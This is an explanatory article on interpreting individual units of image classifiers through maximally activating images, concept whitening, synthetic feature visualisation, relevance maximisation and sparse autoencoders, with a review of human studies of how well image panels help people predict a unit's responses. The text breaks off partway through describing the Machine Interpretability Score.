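# Maximally activating images and concept whitening as explanations of neural-network units

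## What is there to explain about a single unit?

Maximally activating images are the images in a collection that make one unit of a neural network respond most strongly. Researchers usually show nine or ten of them side by side to illustrate what the unit does. Concept whitening is a newer technique with a related aim. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) described it as a layer that changes a network during training so that chosen units respond to concepts people have named in advance, such as "airplane". People still mostly use a panel of maximally activating images to see what such a unit does.

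Neuroscientists studied single cells by looking for the images that excite them before these networks existed. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the machine-learning practice as the counterpart of that experiment, in which researchers find the inputs that activate a component most strongly and then infer its function from them. Inferring the function is harder than finding the inputs.

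Nobody writes a network's components by hand, so nobody knows beforehand what any of them does. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons to find out. Engineers who understand a network can catch a failure before it does harm and trace its cause, the law may entitle people to contest an automated decision about them, and a network that outperforms older scientific models may contain knowledge that scientists lack.

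### One photograph, from pixels to a score

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family of networks that includes ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. ResNet-18 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including "airliner", from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A photograph of an airliner above a runway enters the network as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers.

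Everything after that is arithmetic done in layers, and each layer takes numbers from earlier layers as its input. The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels, with a weight for each of the three colours at every pixel. At each position on the photograph, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and matching negative weights on its right half gives a large number wherever a bright area has a dark one to its right, and roughly zero on an even patch of sky. Training sets the weights through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors on labelled examples.

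The first layer moves each filter two pixels at a time, so each filter produces a 112 by 112 grid of numbers. The grid is called a feature map, and its numbers are called activations. A channel is the part of the layer that belongs to one filter, which applies the same weights at every position.

Later layers process the feature maps in the same way that the first layer processed the pixels. The maps become coarser and more numerous, going from 64 maps of 56 by 56 to 512 maps of 7 by 7. A value near the end of the network depends on a large part of the photograph and on combinations of earlier patterns, so late channels can respond to whole objects, while early ones respond to edges and colours. The network then averages each of the last 512 maps down to one number. It computes each of 1,000 class scores as a weighted sum of those 512 numbers, with different weights for each class, and a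 formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, such as "airliner".

A unit is one component of a layer whose response can be measured. In an image network it is usually a whole channel, and sometimes a single neuron, meaning one channel at one position. The term is used loosely. Nguyen and colleagues treat "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" as synonyms, while *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) includes any function that turns an input into a single number. The notation is more settled. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), $a_i^l(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ for image $x$. The neuron's activations over a collection of images $\mathcal{D}$, called the probing dataset, form its activation distribution, $\{a_i^l(x) \mid x \in \mathcal{D}\}$,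 and the maximally activating images are those with the highest activations. For a channel, the grid of activations must first be reduced to one number, such as its mean or maximum.

Together, the 512 averages that ResNet-18 computes for the airliner photograph are the coordinates of a point in the layer's 512-dimensional latent space. Each unit is an axis of this space, and its activation is the point's position along that axis. We can also measure activation along a direction that runs between the axes. To do this, we multiply each coordinate by the direction's component along that axis and add the results. For example, if two units have activations 3 and 4, a direction made of 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second has activation 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

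It is unclear whether the axes deserve more attention than other directions. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random directions often look interpretable too, though less often than the axes do. In an ordinary network, any match between an axis and a human concept is a by-product of training. Concept whitening tries to produce this match deliberately by rotating the latent space until chosen axes line up with chosen concepts.

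### Three questions about an airplane unit

Suppose someone runs 50,000 photographs through ResNet-18 and finds that, for one channel in the last layer, the nine photographs with the highest activations all show airplanes in flight. People might naturally call this channel the airplane unit. The nine photographs are evidence of what the unit responds to in general, over a whole collection of images. They do not necessarily explain why the unit responded to a particular photograph or why the network gave the answer it did, though people tend to read them as explaining both.

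The unit responds to airplanes across the 50,000 photographs, but in the photograph of the airliner above the runway it responds mostly to the long white roof of the terminal. Its average activation on that photograph is 2.0, which is high. Painting sky over the airplane lowers the activation only to 1.8, while painting over the roof and leaving the airplane in place lowers it to 0.3.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit has a high activation for a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Finding out requires attribution, a different kind of method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a given activation or output.

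We can also ask how much the unit contributed to the network's answer, "airliner", which is correct. In ResNet-18 the class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's averages, so the unit's exact contribution to a class score is its average activation times its weight for that class. Suppose its weight is 0.05 for "airliner" and 0.04 for the runner-up, "warplane". The unit then contributes 0.1 of the "airliner" score of 11.4 and 0.08 of the "warplane" score of 8.1. Deleting the unit lowers the scores to 11.3 and 8.02, so the answer stays the same and the margin shrinks only from 3.3 to 3.28. The unit detects airplanes very well but contributed almost nothing to the network's recognising this one, while another channel, whose top nine images have nothing in common that anyone can name, may have contributed three points.

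Chen and colleagues write a classifier as $f(x) = g(\Phi(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the part of the network that maps an image to a point in latent space and $g$ is the part that maps that point to an answer. Selecting a unit's top images requires only $\Phi$. Replacing $g$ with a completely different function would leave those images unchanged, so they cannot by themselves be evidence about how $g$ uses the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same distinction. They define the goal of an input-based explanation as a readable approximation of the function from input to activation, and treat output-based explanations, which describe a unit's effect on the network's output, as a different type.

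Real airplane units exist. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, another convolutional network, which they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The training data had no "airplane" label, only scenes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but unit 150 in the last convolutional layer still learned to respond to airplanes. On ImageNet pictures, which were not used in training, the rule "airplane if the peak activation is above 23.4" had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. This is strong evidence about what unit 150 responds to in general, but it does not alone show whether VGG-16 uses the unit to recognise a hangar.

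To test what units contribute to answers, Bau and colleagues forced selected units to output zero and measured accuracy again. For "ski resort", removing the four most important of the layer's 512 units cut balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units with readable meanings can therefore matter a great deal to an answer, but showing this required intervening on the network.

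Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, turns this point into a definition. Part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben doubts that single units generally meet the second condition. In one ResNet, up to 37 units match "airplane" by a common but rather lax standard, which requires the region where a unit is most active and the region showing the concept to share only 4% of their combined area. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would only slightly reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes.

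That is a guess, extrapolated from earlier removal experiments with an average loss of around 8% on the affected class. The later results for VGG-16 look much less consistent with it. Removing the twenty most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, averaged over all 365 scenes. The two claims can still both be true, because Bau and colleagues chose their twenty units for importance, while the 37 airplane units qualify by resemblance to a concept. The two properties are somewhat related, since the units that mattered to many scenes in VGG-16 also matched concepts more closely, but this does not justify inferring one from the other for a particular unit.

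### Format and origin

Explanations of units come in three formats. An image panel shows real or synthetic inputs that strongly activate the unit. A textual explanation describes what the unit responds to in a word, phrase or sentence, such as "airplanes against a clear sky". A readable model is a rule, formula, small decision tree or set of weights that predicts the unit's activation or the network's output.

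A separate distinction is between post hoc explanations and interpretability by design. A post hoc explanation is made for a finished network and leaves the network unchanged. A network is interpretable by design if it is built or trained so that some of its parts have a readable meaning from the start. Zhang and colleagues treat the two distinctions as separate dimensions in their survey, and the literature they cover shows why. Decision trees, for example, appear in both categories, since some methods extract a tree from a trained network and others add a penalty during training that pushes the network towards behaving like a tree. A panel of top images for unit 150 of VGG-16 is post hoc, but panels can also be made for units in a network that is interpretable by design.

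Concept whitening is interpretable by design, and its explanations are usually visual. Chen and colleagues class it as an inherently interpretable model, but note that it clarifies what a network is doing without fully explaining the computation. To show that an axis has aligned with its concept, they sort a set of images by activation along the axis and display the top ten, as one would for a unit in an ordinary network. Training assigns the axis a concept and encourages it to align with that concept, but the top images are still evidence about what the axis responds to in general. Measuring how much a concept contributes to the network's answers takes a separate calculation.

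A unit's label does not always match the images that activate it most. Chen and colleagues put a whitening layer at different depths of ResNet-18. At the 16th layer, the top ten images on each axis shared a single meaning, but at the 2nd layer, the top images on the "airplane" axis mostly had a white or grey object in the middle of a blue background. A white sailboat on blue water would probably activate that axis too, although the label suggests otherwise.

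## How are maximally activating images found?

The top ten images on Chen and colleagues' "airplane" axis came from a search that works for any unit in any image network. The search requires no retraining or labels, but its results depend a good deal on the rule for scoring images and on the collection searched.

### The search, step by step

A researcher first chooses a probing dataset, often from images that the network did not train on. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used ImageNet's validation images. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes a search through about 10 million rectangular image regions.

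Every image then goes through the network once. A single pass gives the feature maps of all the units in a layer, so 50,000 passes through ResNet-18 are enough to study all 512 channels of its last layer. The researcher then reduces each 7 by 7 grid to one number. Let $A(x)$ be the grid for image $x$, with $h$ rows and $w$ columns. Two common scores are the mean and the maximum:

$$a_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{p,q} A_{pq}(x), \qquad a_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_{p,q} A_{pq}(x).$$

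With either score as $a$, the researcher sorts the $n$ images of the probing dataset $\mathcal{D}$ from highest to lowest and keeps the first $k$:

$$a(x_1) \ge a(x_2) \ge \dots \ge a(x_n), \qquad \mathcal{X}_k = \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}.$$

Zeiler and Fergus showed nine images per unit, and *Rich feature hierarchies* showed sixteen. The search through regions also involved removing any region that overlapped too much with a higher-scoring one, because otherwise one object could have filled several places in the panel.

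The last step is cropping. Each value in a feature map depends only on a limited part of the photograph, called its receptive field. The researcher finds the highest value in the map and cuts out its receptive field. In late layers this may be nearly the whole picture, but the part that affects the activation in practice is usually much smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this smaller part by taking a unit's top images, making about 5,000 copies of each with a small random patch covering a different spot in every copy, and recording how much the activation changed. For units at the end of the convolutional layers in a scene classifier, it averaged 72 by 72 pixels, about a seventh of the area of the 195 by 195 pixel receptive field that the architecture allowed.

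Even a tight crop can contain several things, so Zeiler and Fergus ran the network's operations backwards to narrow down what had activated a unit. They kept one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and worked back layer by layer to the pixels. The network's pooling steps keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the researchers recorded the position of each of those values and put it back there. For one fifth-layer unit, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the backward projections showed grass in the background of all of them. Zeiler and Fergus also checked some projections by sliding a grey square over the photograph. Activity in the feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection.

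### Mean or maximum?

Suppose a channel produces a 2 by 2 map for each of two photographs. One shows a small airplane in a corner, and its map has the values 8, 0, 0 and 0. The other shows open sky, and its map has a 3 in every cell. Sorting by maximum puts the airplane first, 8 to 3, while sorting by mean puts the sky first, 3 to 2. Over 50,000 photographs, the two rules could produce sets of top images with none in common, and people could reasonably call the same channel an airplane unit or a sky unit depending on which set they saw.

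Chen and colleagues recommend the mean for simple patterns such as textures, which spread across the whole map, and the maximum for objects, which usually occur in one place. They also describe a compromise, which takes the maximum within each small block of the map and then averages those maxima. If the blocks are 2 by 2, a 2 by 2 map has only one block, so the airplane scores 8 and the sky scores 3. In a 4 by 4 map with a single 8 among zeros, the airplane's block maxima are 8, 0, 0 and 0, which average 2. A sky map of the same size with a 3 everywhere scores higher, at 3. Because maps get smaller towards the end of a network, the compromise behaves like the mean in early layers and like the maximum in late ones. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), which describes a later variant of concept whitening, uses the same rule.

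Negative activations are another problem with using the mean. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that an image can contain both features that excite a unit and features that suppress it. These cancel in the average, so the image ranks lower even though part of it excited the unit strongly. Setting negative activations to zero before averaging avoids this.

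In the last layer of ResNet-18, there is a good reason to prefer the mean to the maximum, whatever the unit responds to. The network averages each of that layer's maps before computing class scores, so the sky photograph adds 3 times the channel's weight to a score and the airplane photograph adds 2 times. Sorting by maximum would rank the airplane photograph first, even though the channel had less effect on the network's answer for that photograph.

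### What the dataset and the choice of k can hide

A panel can only show images from the collection used. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) write in *DUNE* that the choice of probing dataset defines the concepts that a researcher can extract. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images, roughly half of them pictures of objects from ImageNet and half pictures of scenes, through two networks with the same architecture, one trained to classify objects and the other to classify scenes. Of the 100 images with the highest average activation in a late layer, 78% came from ImageNet for the object network, but only 24% did for the scene network. They could not have found this difference with a collection of scenes alone.

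A varied image collection is not enough to identify what a unit detects, because things in photographs tend to occur together. If every airplane in a collection stands on a runway, an airplane unit and a runway unit can have the same top images. Telling the units apart requires pictures of each object without the other.

The choice of $k$ can also hide some of what a unit responds to. Nine images out of 50,000 are the top 0.018%, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that they may represent only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit. For example, if a unit's activation reaches 12 for airplanes and 8 for whales, and at least nine airplane photographs score above 8, the panel contains no whales. Adding more airplane photographs to the collection would push the whales further down the list, although the unit would be the same.

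A larger $k$ gives other kinds of image a better chance of appearing but makes the panel harder to summarise. Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the top 60 images for each unit and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. In each layer, only around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. Smaller panels sometimes reveal a mixture as well. *Rich feature hierarchies* includes a unit whose top sixteen regions show both dog faces and arrays of dots.

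### Making an image instead of finding one

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, ran into the same difficulty. They saw no obvious way to decide how many top images to keep or how to work out what the images had in common. They also saw no need to restrict the search to existing images, and proposed looking for the best image of any kind:

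$$x^* = \underset{\lVert x \rVert = \rho}{\arg\max}\; a(x).$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert$, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\rho$ is a fixed number. Without this limit on the norm, the problem may have no solution. For example, if a unit multiplies two pixels by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results, doubling both pixels doubles its activation, so there is no highest value. If the norm has to be 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This input is proportional to the weights, so for a simple first-layer unit the method just returns the filter.

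Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. It starts with random pixels and calculates, for each pixel, how the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the required norm, and they stopped when the activation had almost ceased to rise. The calculation resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. On small networks that had learned from handwritten digits or tiny patches of natural images, nine random starting points mostly led to roughly the same pattern.

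In larger networks the basic method tends to produce noise. For example, Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" even though it contains no recognisable pepper. This happens partly because an image has so many pixel values to adjust. If each value moves by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by about $\delta$ times the sum of the sizes of all the gradients. With 150,528 values, changes too small to notice can together produce a very strong response. The noise also has a characteristic fine-grained texture, which *Feature Visualization* attributes partly to layers that skip pixels or pool them, though it says nobody fully understands it.

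The usual remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural images and maximises $a(x) - R(x)$ instead. One common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, the differences add up to 3, while in the row 0, 0, 1, 1 they add up to 1. If the alternating row has an activation of 10 and the smoother row 9, the penalised scores are 7 and 8, so the smoother row scores higher. However, real edges and fine textures also incur the penalty.

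Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes build up. A stronger approach is to generate the image with a second network. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture, so that gradient ascent changes the code instead of the pixels. The resulting images are much more natural, but *Feature Visualization* notes that it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. The article places all these methods on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to a search through real images. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic, but they also bring back the misleading correlations found in real photographs.

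A synthetic image can help separate what excites a unit from what merely accompanies it, since it can show an airplane without a runway. But it usually shows only one extreme case. For one unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, optimisation produced a picture that suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. When the researchers generated several images at once and also optimised them to differ from each other, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Real images broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The researchers got a better hypothesis from the synthetic images and could test it on photographs, which is a good reason to use both. Achtibat and colleagues nevertheless concentrated on real images, partly because user studies had found synthetic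 ones harder to interpret.

### Ranking images by contribution

Neither method accounts for what the rest of the network does with a unit's activation. Achtibat and colleagues proposed relevance maximisation to address this. It follows the same procedure as for maximally activating images, but sorts the images by how much the unit contributed to a chosen output, such as the score for "dog".

To calculate the contribution, they use layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each of those shares in turn, and so on back through the network. Suppose unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and passes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. If $z_j$ is the total that $j$ receives and $R_j$ is the relevance of $j$, then $i$ receives the share

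$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j,$$

and its relevance is the sum of its shares from all the units it feeds.

Ranking images by activation and by relevance can give different results. Suppose unit $u$ feeds a later unit that subtracts another unit, $v$, from $u$ and outputs zero if the result is negative. For a photograph of a harbour, $u$ is 10 and $v$ is 12, so the later unit outputs zero and $u$ receives no relevance from it. For a photograph of an airfield, $u$ is 4 and $v$ is 1, so the output is 3. If the later unit's relevance is also 3, then $u$ receives 4/3 of it, which is 4, and $v$ receives −1. The harbour activates $u$ more, but $u$ contributes to the later unit's output only for the airfield.

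Achtibat and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement is common in real networks. For one strongly activating neuron in a ResNet, the correlation between activation and relevance was 0.55. In a version of VGG-16, they examined several channels that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images with the highest activations suggested that the channels detected white strokes, while the images with the highest relevance showed more specifically that the network used them to detect white strokes in written characters. One channel helped the network recognise whistles, mops and can openers from similar watermarks, but it also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or a spider's web.

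However, an image can rank high by relevance even when the unit contributed little. In ResNet-18's last layer, the formula reduces to average activation times weight. The airplane unit in the earlier example had a weight of 0.05 for "airliner". Multiplying every image's average activation by 0.05 does not change their order, so the unit's most relevant images for "airliner" would be the same as its top images by average activation, as they would if the weight were 5. Relevance maximisation can select different images in earlier layers, or when the chosen class varies from image to image, but readers still need the relevance scores to know whether the unit mattered.

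### From single cells to sparse autoencoders

Neurophysiologists call the images that excite a cell most strongly its preferred stimuli. After Hubel and Wiesel's work on edges, others used the same approach to find cells that respond to faces or to the actress Halle Berry. Erhan and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks in 2009, and Zeiler and Fergus put it to practical use four years later. Their pictures of an existing classifier's first two layers showed gaps in the patterns it detected and artefacts from moving the filters four pixels at a time. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two, and the network then classified images more accurately.

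In Zhou and colleagues' study, workers' labels showed that a network trained only on scenes had developed many units that respond to objects. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced open-source tools for watching activations change in response to live webcam video and for making regularised synthetic images. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* brought together the competing forms of regularisation and published synthetic images for every channel of GoogLeNet.

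Researchers still use top images in 2026, but often to study units that they have added to a network themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. The aim is to separate meanings that are mixed together in the original units. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the original network describes each patch of an image with 768 numbers, $x$. The autoencoder converts these into 8,192 features, $z$, and then tries to reconstruct the original numbers:

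$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to reduce the reconstruction error plus 0.01 times the average size of the features. The second term pushes most features towards zero. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends the technique to image generators and to models that combine images with language.

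Training does not name the features, so researchers interpret them by looking at their top images. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes feature 3067, whose top images share a white throat and black eyes. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) call this common practice but show that it can be ambiguous. For example, two features may respond to the same regions of nearly the same images even though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

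To resolve such cases, Gu and colleagues change a feature in a real photograph and look at the result. They replace $h$, the network's description of a patch, with $h + (\gamma - 1)z_k w_k$, where $z_k$ is the feature's activation and $w_k$ is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A decoder then turns the altered descriptions back into a picture.

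One study tested how informative different kinds of evidence were by asking a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two similar photographs activated a feature more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For features of the image model DINOv3 on a dataset of bird photographs, top-activating images alone gave 66.3%. Adding images with low activations raised this to 73.0%, and adding altered pictures raised it further to 74.8%. On ImageNet, low-activation images also helped, but adding altered pictures to them reduced accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%.

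Bağcı and colleagues use top images as data for an algorithm that splits units that have several meanings. For each of a unit's strongest activations, they calculate how much every unit in the previous layer contributed, and they group activations with similar contributions. If a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, its activations should form three groups, because different earlier units detect each of these. The algorithm then divides the original unit's incoming weights among three new units, whose activations before any ReLU always add up to the original unit's. The network's outputs therefore stay the same, and each new unit has its own top images.

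## Do these images help people predict a unit's response?

If a panel of images explains a unit, people who have seen the panel should predict the unit's responses to new images better than people who have not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, measures how useful an explanation is by comparing $p_1$, the chance that people who have it predict a network's behaviour correctly, with $p_0$, the chance for people who don't:

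$$\text{utility} = p_1 - p_0.$$

Measuring how much an explanation helps requires people's scores both with and without it. When people who have seen a panel choose correctly between two images 80% of the time, the panel has added 30 percentage points if they would have scored 50% without it, but only 5 if they would have scored 75%.

In 2020, researchers began running such experiments on units inside image classifiers. The early studies tested ordinary units, mostly in GoogLeNet. The newest studies, from 2026, test the features of sparse autoencoders and use different tasks, partly because one research team found a flaw in the original task.

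### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the natural images that most strongly activate a channel with synthetic ones. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, such as GoogLeNet.) For each channel, participants saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it more strongly.

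In the first experiment, ten people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when they saw no panel. They scored 82 ± 4% with synthetic images and 92 ± 2% with natural photographs (margins are two standard errors). When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural photographs, and more often certain. This advantage surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs as a simple baseline and expected the synthetic images to do better.

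In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 91% against 72%. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Scores were slightly higher for units that earlier researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret than for random units, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the panel contained one strongly activating image and no weak ones, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

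Natural photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were natural photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right ones to test because people mostly want to know how units behave on them. That is reasonable, but the result shows only which kind of picture is more useful for this particular task, not which represents the unit's function more accurately. The task was also easy, because the researchers deliberately took the test photographs from the extremes of the unit's responses to find out how well people could do at best.

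### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

People can recognise an image that strongly activates a unit without knowing what in the image the unit responds to. Suppose all nine images in a panel show airplanes on runways, and one test photograph shows another airplane on a runway while the other shows a bowl of soup. Almost anyone would choose the airplane, and they would be right whether the unit responds to airplanes, runways or grey concrete.

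Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, devised a task that separates these possibilities. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict how it changes when the image changes. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each with a uniform colour. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. In the runway example, one copy might have the airplane covered and the other the runway.

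Synthetic images had no clear advantage over other panels when the study tested 323 crowd workers, although their supporters say that they isolate the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it. Each worker saw one type of panel or none. Those with synthetic images scored 67 ± 4%, and those with natural photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch scored 66% to 67%. People without a panel scored 60 ± 3%, so the panels added about 7 points, compared with about 40 for natural photographs in the earlier task. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the small gain, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

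People could score 60% without a panel because the photographs themselves contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible would have scored about 63%, as would always choosing the copy in which the square hides the plainer area. With panels, people scored only about 4 points higher than these rules, which require no knowledge of the unit.

A lack of causal understanding explains only part of the drop from 92% to 67%. The two copies often differed much less in activation than a unit's strongest and weakest photographs do, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A square also covers the responsible part of an image only roughly. Still, a panel can mislead people about causes even when they recognise strong activators perfectly. The airplane unit from the first section responded to one airport photograph mainly because of the terminal's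 white roof. Someone who had seen the unit's nine airplanes would probably predict that covering the airplane would affect the response most.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes an experiment on this kind of unusual case. For each of 50 GoogLeNet units, the researchers found a piece of a photograph that activated the unit strongly but was represented by the network very differently from the unit's top image. Participants then chose between two other pieces, one that activated the unit and one that did not. The network represented both much like the first piece, so general resemblance was little help.

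Of the roughly 300 participants, those who saw the unit's top image scored 55.9%. Those who saw an "accentuated" version of the unusual image, which gradient ascent had altered to exaggerate whatever activated the unit, scored 58.4%, and those who saw no explanation scored 50.3%. The article reports that accentuation improved predictions significantly (p = 0.021), but this is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about 5 points for each group, twice the gap between the two kinds of explanation. Accuracy was highest with no explanation for 17 units and with the top image for 14. A full panel of nine images might have done better than one, but the result gives little reason to expect a unit's top image to explain its less typical responses.

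### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, this time to test whether units become easier to understand as networks grow. This was plausible because a network with more units has less need for any one unit to respond to several unrelated things. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, trained on collections of 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

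With natural photographs, people scored about 80% for all nine networks, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network for which the researchers made them. They helped more for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, but still less than photographs did.

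These scores depended heavily on the choice of test photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with the same panels but used photographs from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations and below. A photograph at the 99th percentile ranks roughly 500th in a collection of 50,000, which is still a very strong response, but accuracy fell sharply with natural panels and almost to 50% with synthetic ones. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and it did not reliably stay high for the units that people had understood best in the easy version.

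It might be unfair to expect a panel to help with these photographs if they activate the unit for a different reason from the top nine. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations to check this, and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes a different reason less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two kinds of image with overlapping activations can also produce a single smooth peak. Either way, people who had studied the panel knew surprisingly little about how the unit responded to images just below the top.

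Even the 80% overstates what people learned from the strongest images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, noticed that participants could find the answer by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show flowers, and one of the test photographs shows a flower, the other photograph is probably correct, whatever it shows. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongest images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, about 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the weak images.

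If the weak images contained no useful information, people should now have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them). ResNet-50 had seemed more interpretable in the 2023 study, with 83% to ViT-B/32's 80%. But its score was 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32's was about 26 points above, so ViT-B/32 now seemed more interpretable.

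Elimination is only partly a flaw, because knowing what a unit ignores is part of knowing the unit. Low-activation images also helped the language model in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Elimination can't explain the whole effect, since Borowski and colleagues' participants scored 73% after seeing one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones. But because elimination can contribute to the score, researchers can't credit the whole score to the top images or compare two networks by their raw scores.

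### Replacing people with a measure of similarity

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed a computer version of the human test. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which uses DreamSim, a program trained on human judgements of how alike two images look.

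Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating images in the panel and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. For a test photograph $q$, let $s(q, E)$ be its average similarity to the images in $E$. The first step is to calculate how much more the photograph resembles the strong images than the weak ones:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the test photograph with the high activation and $q^-$ the one with the low activation, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

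$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

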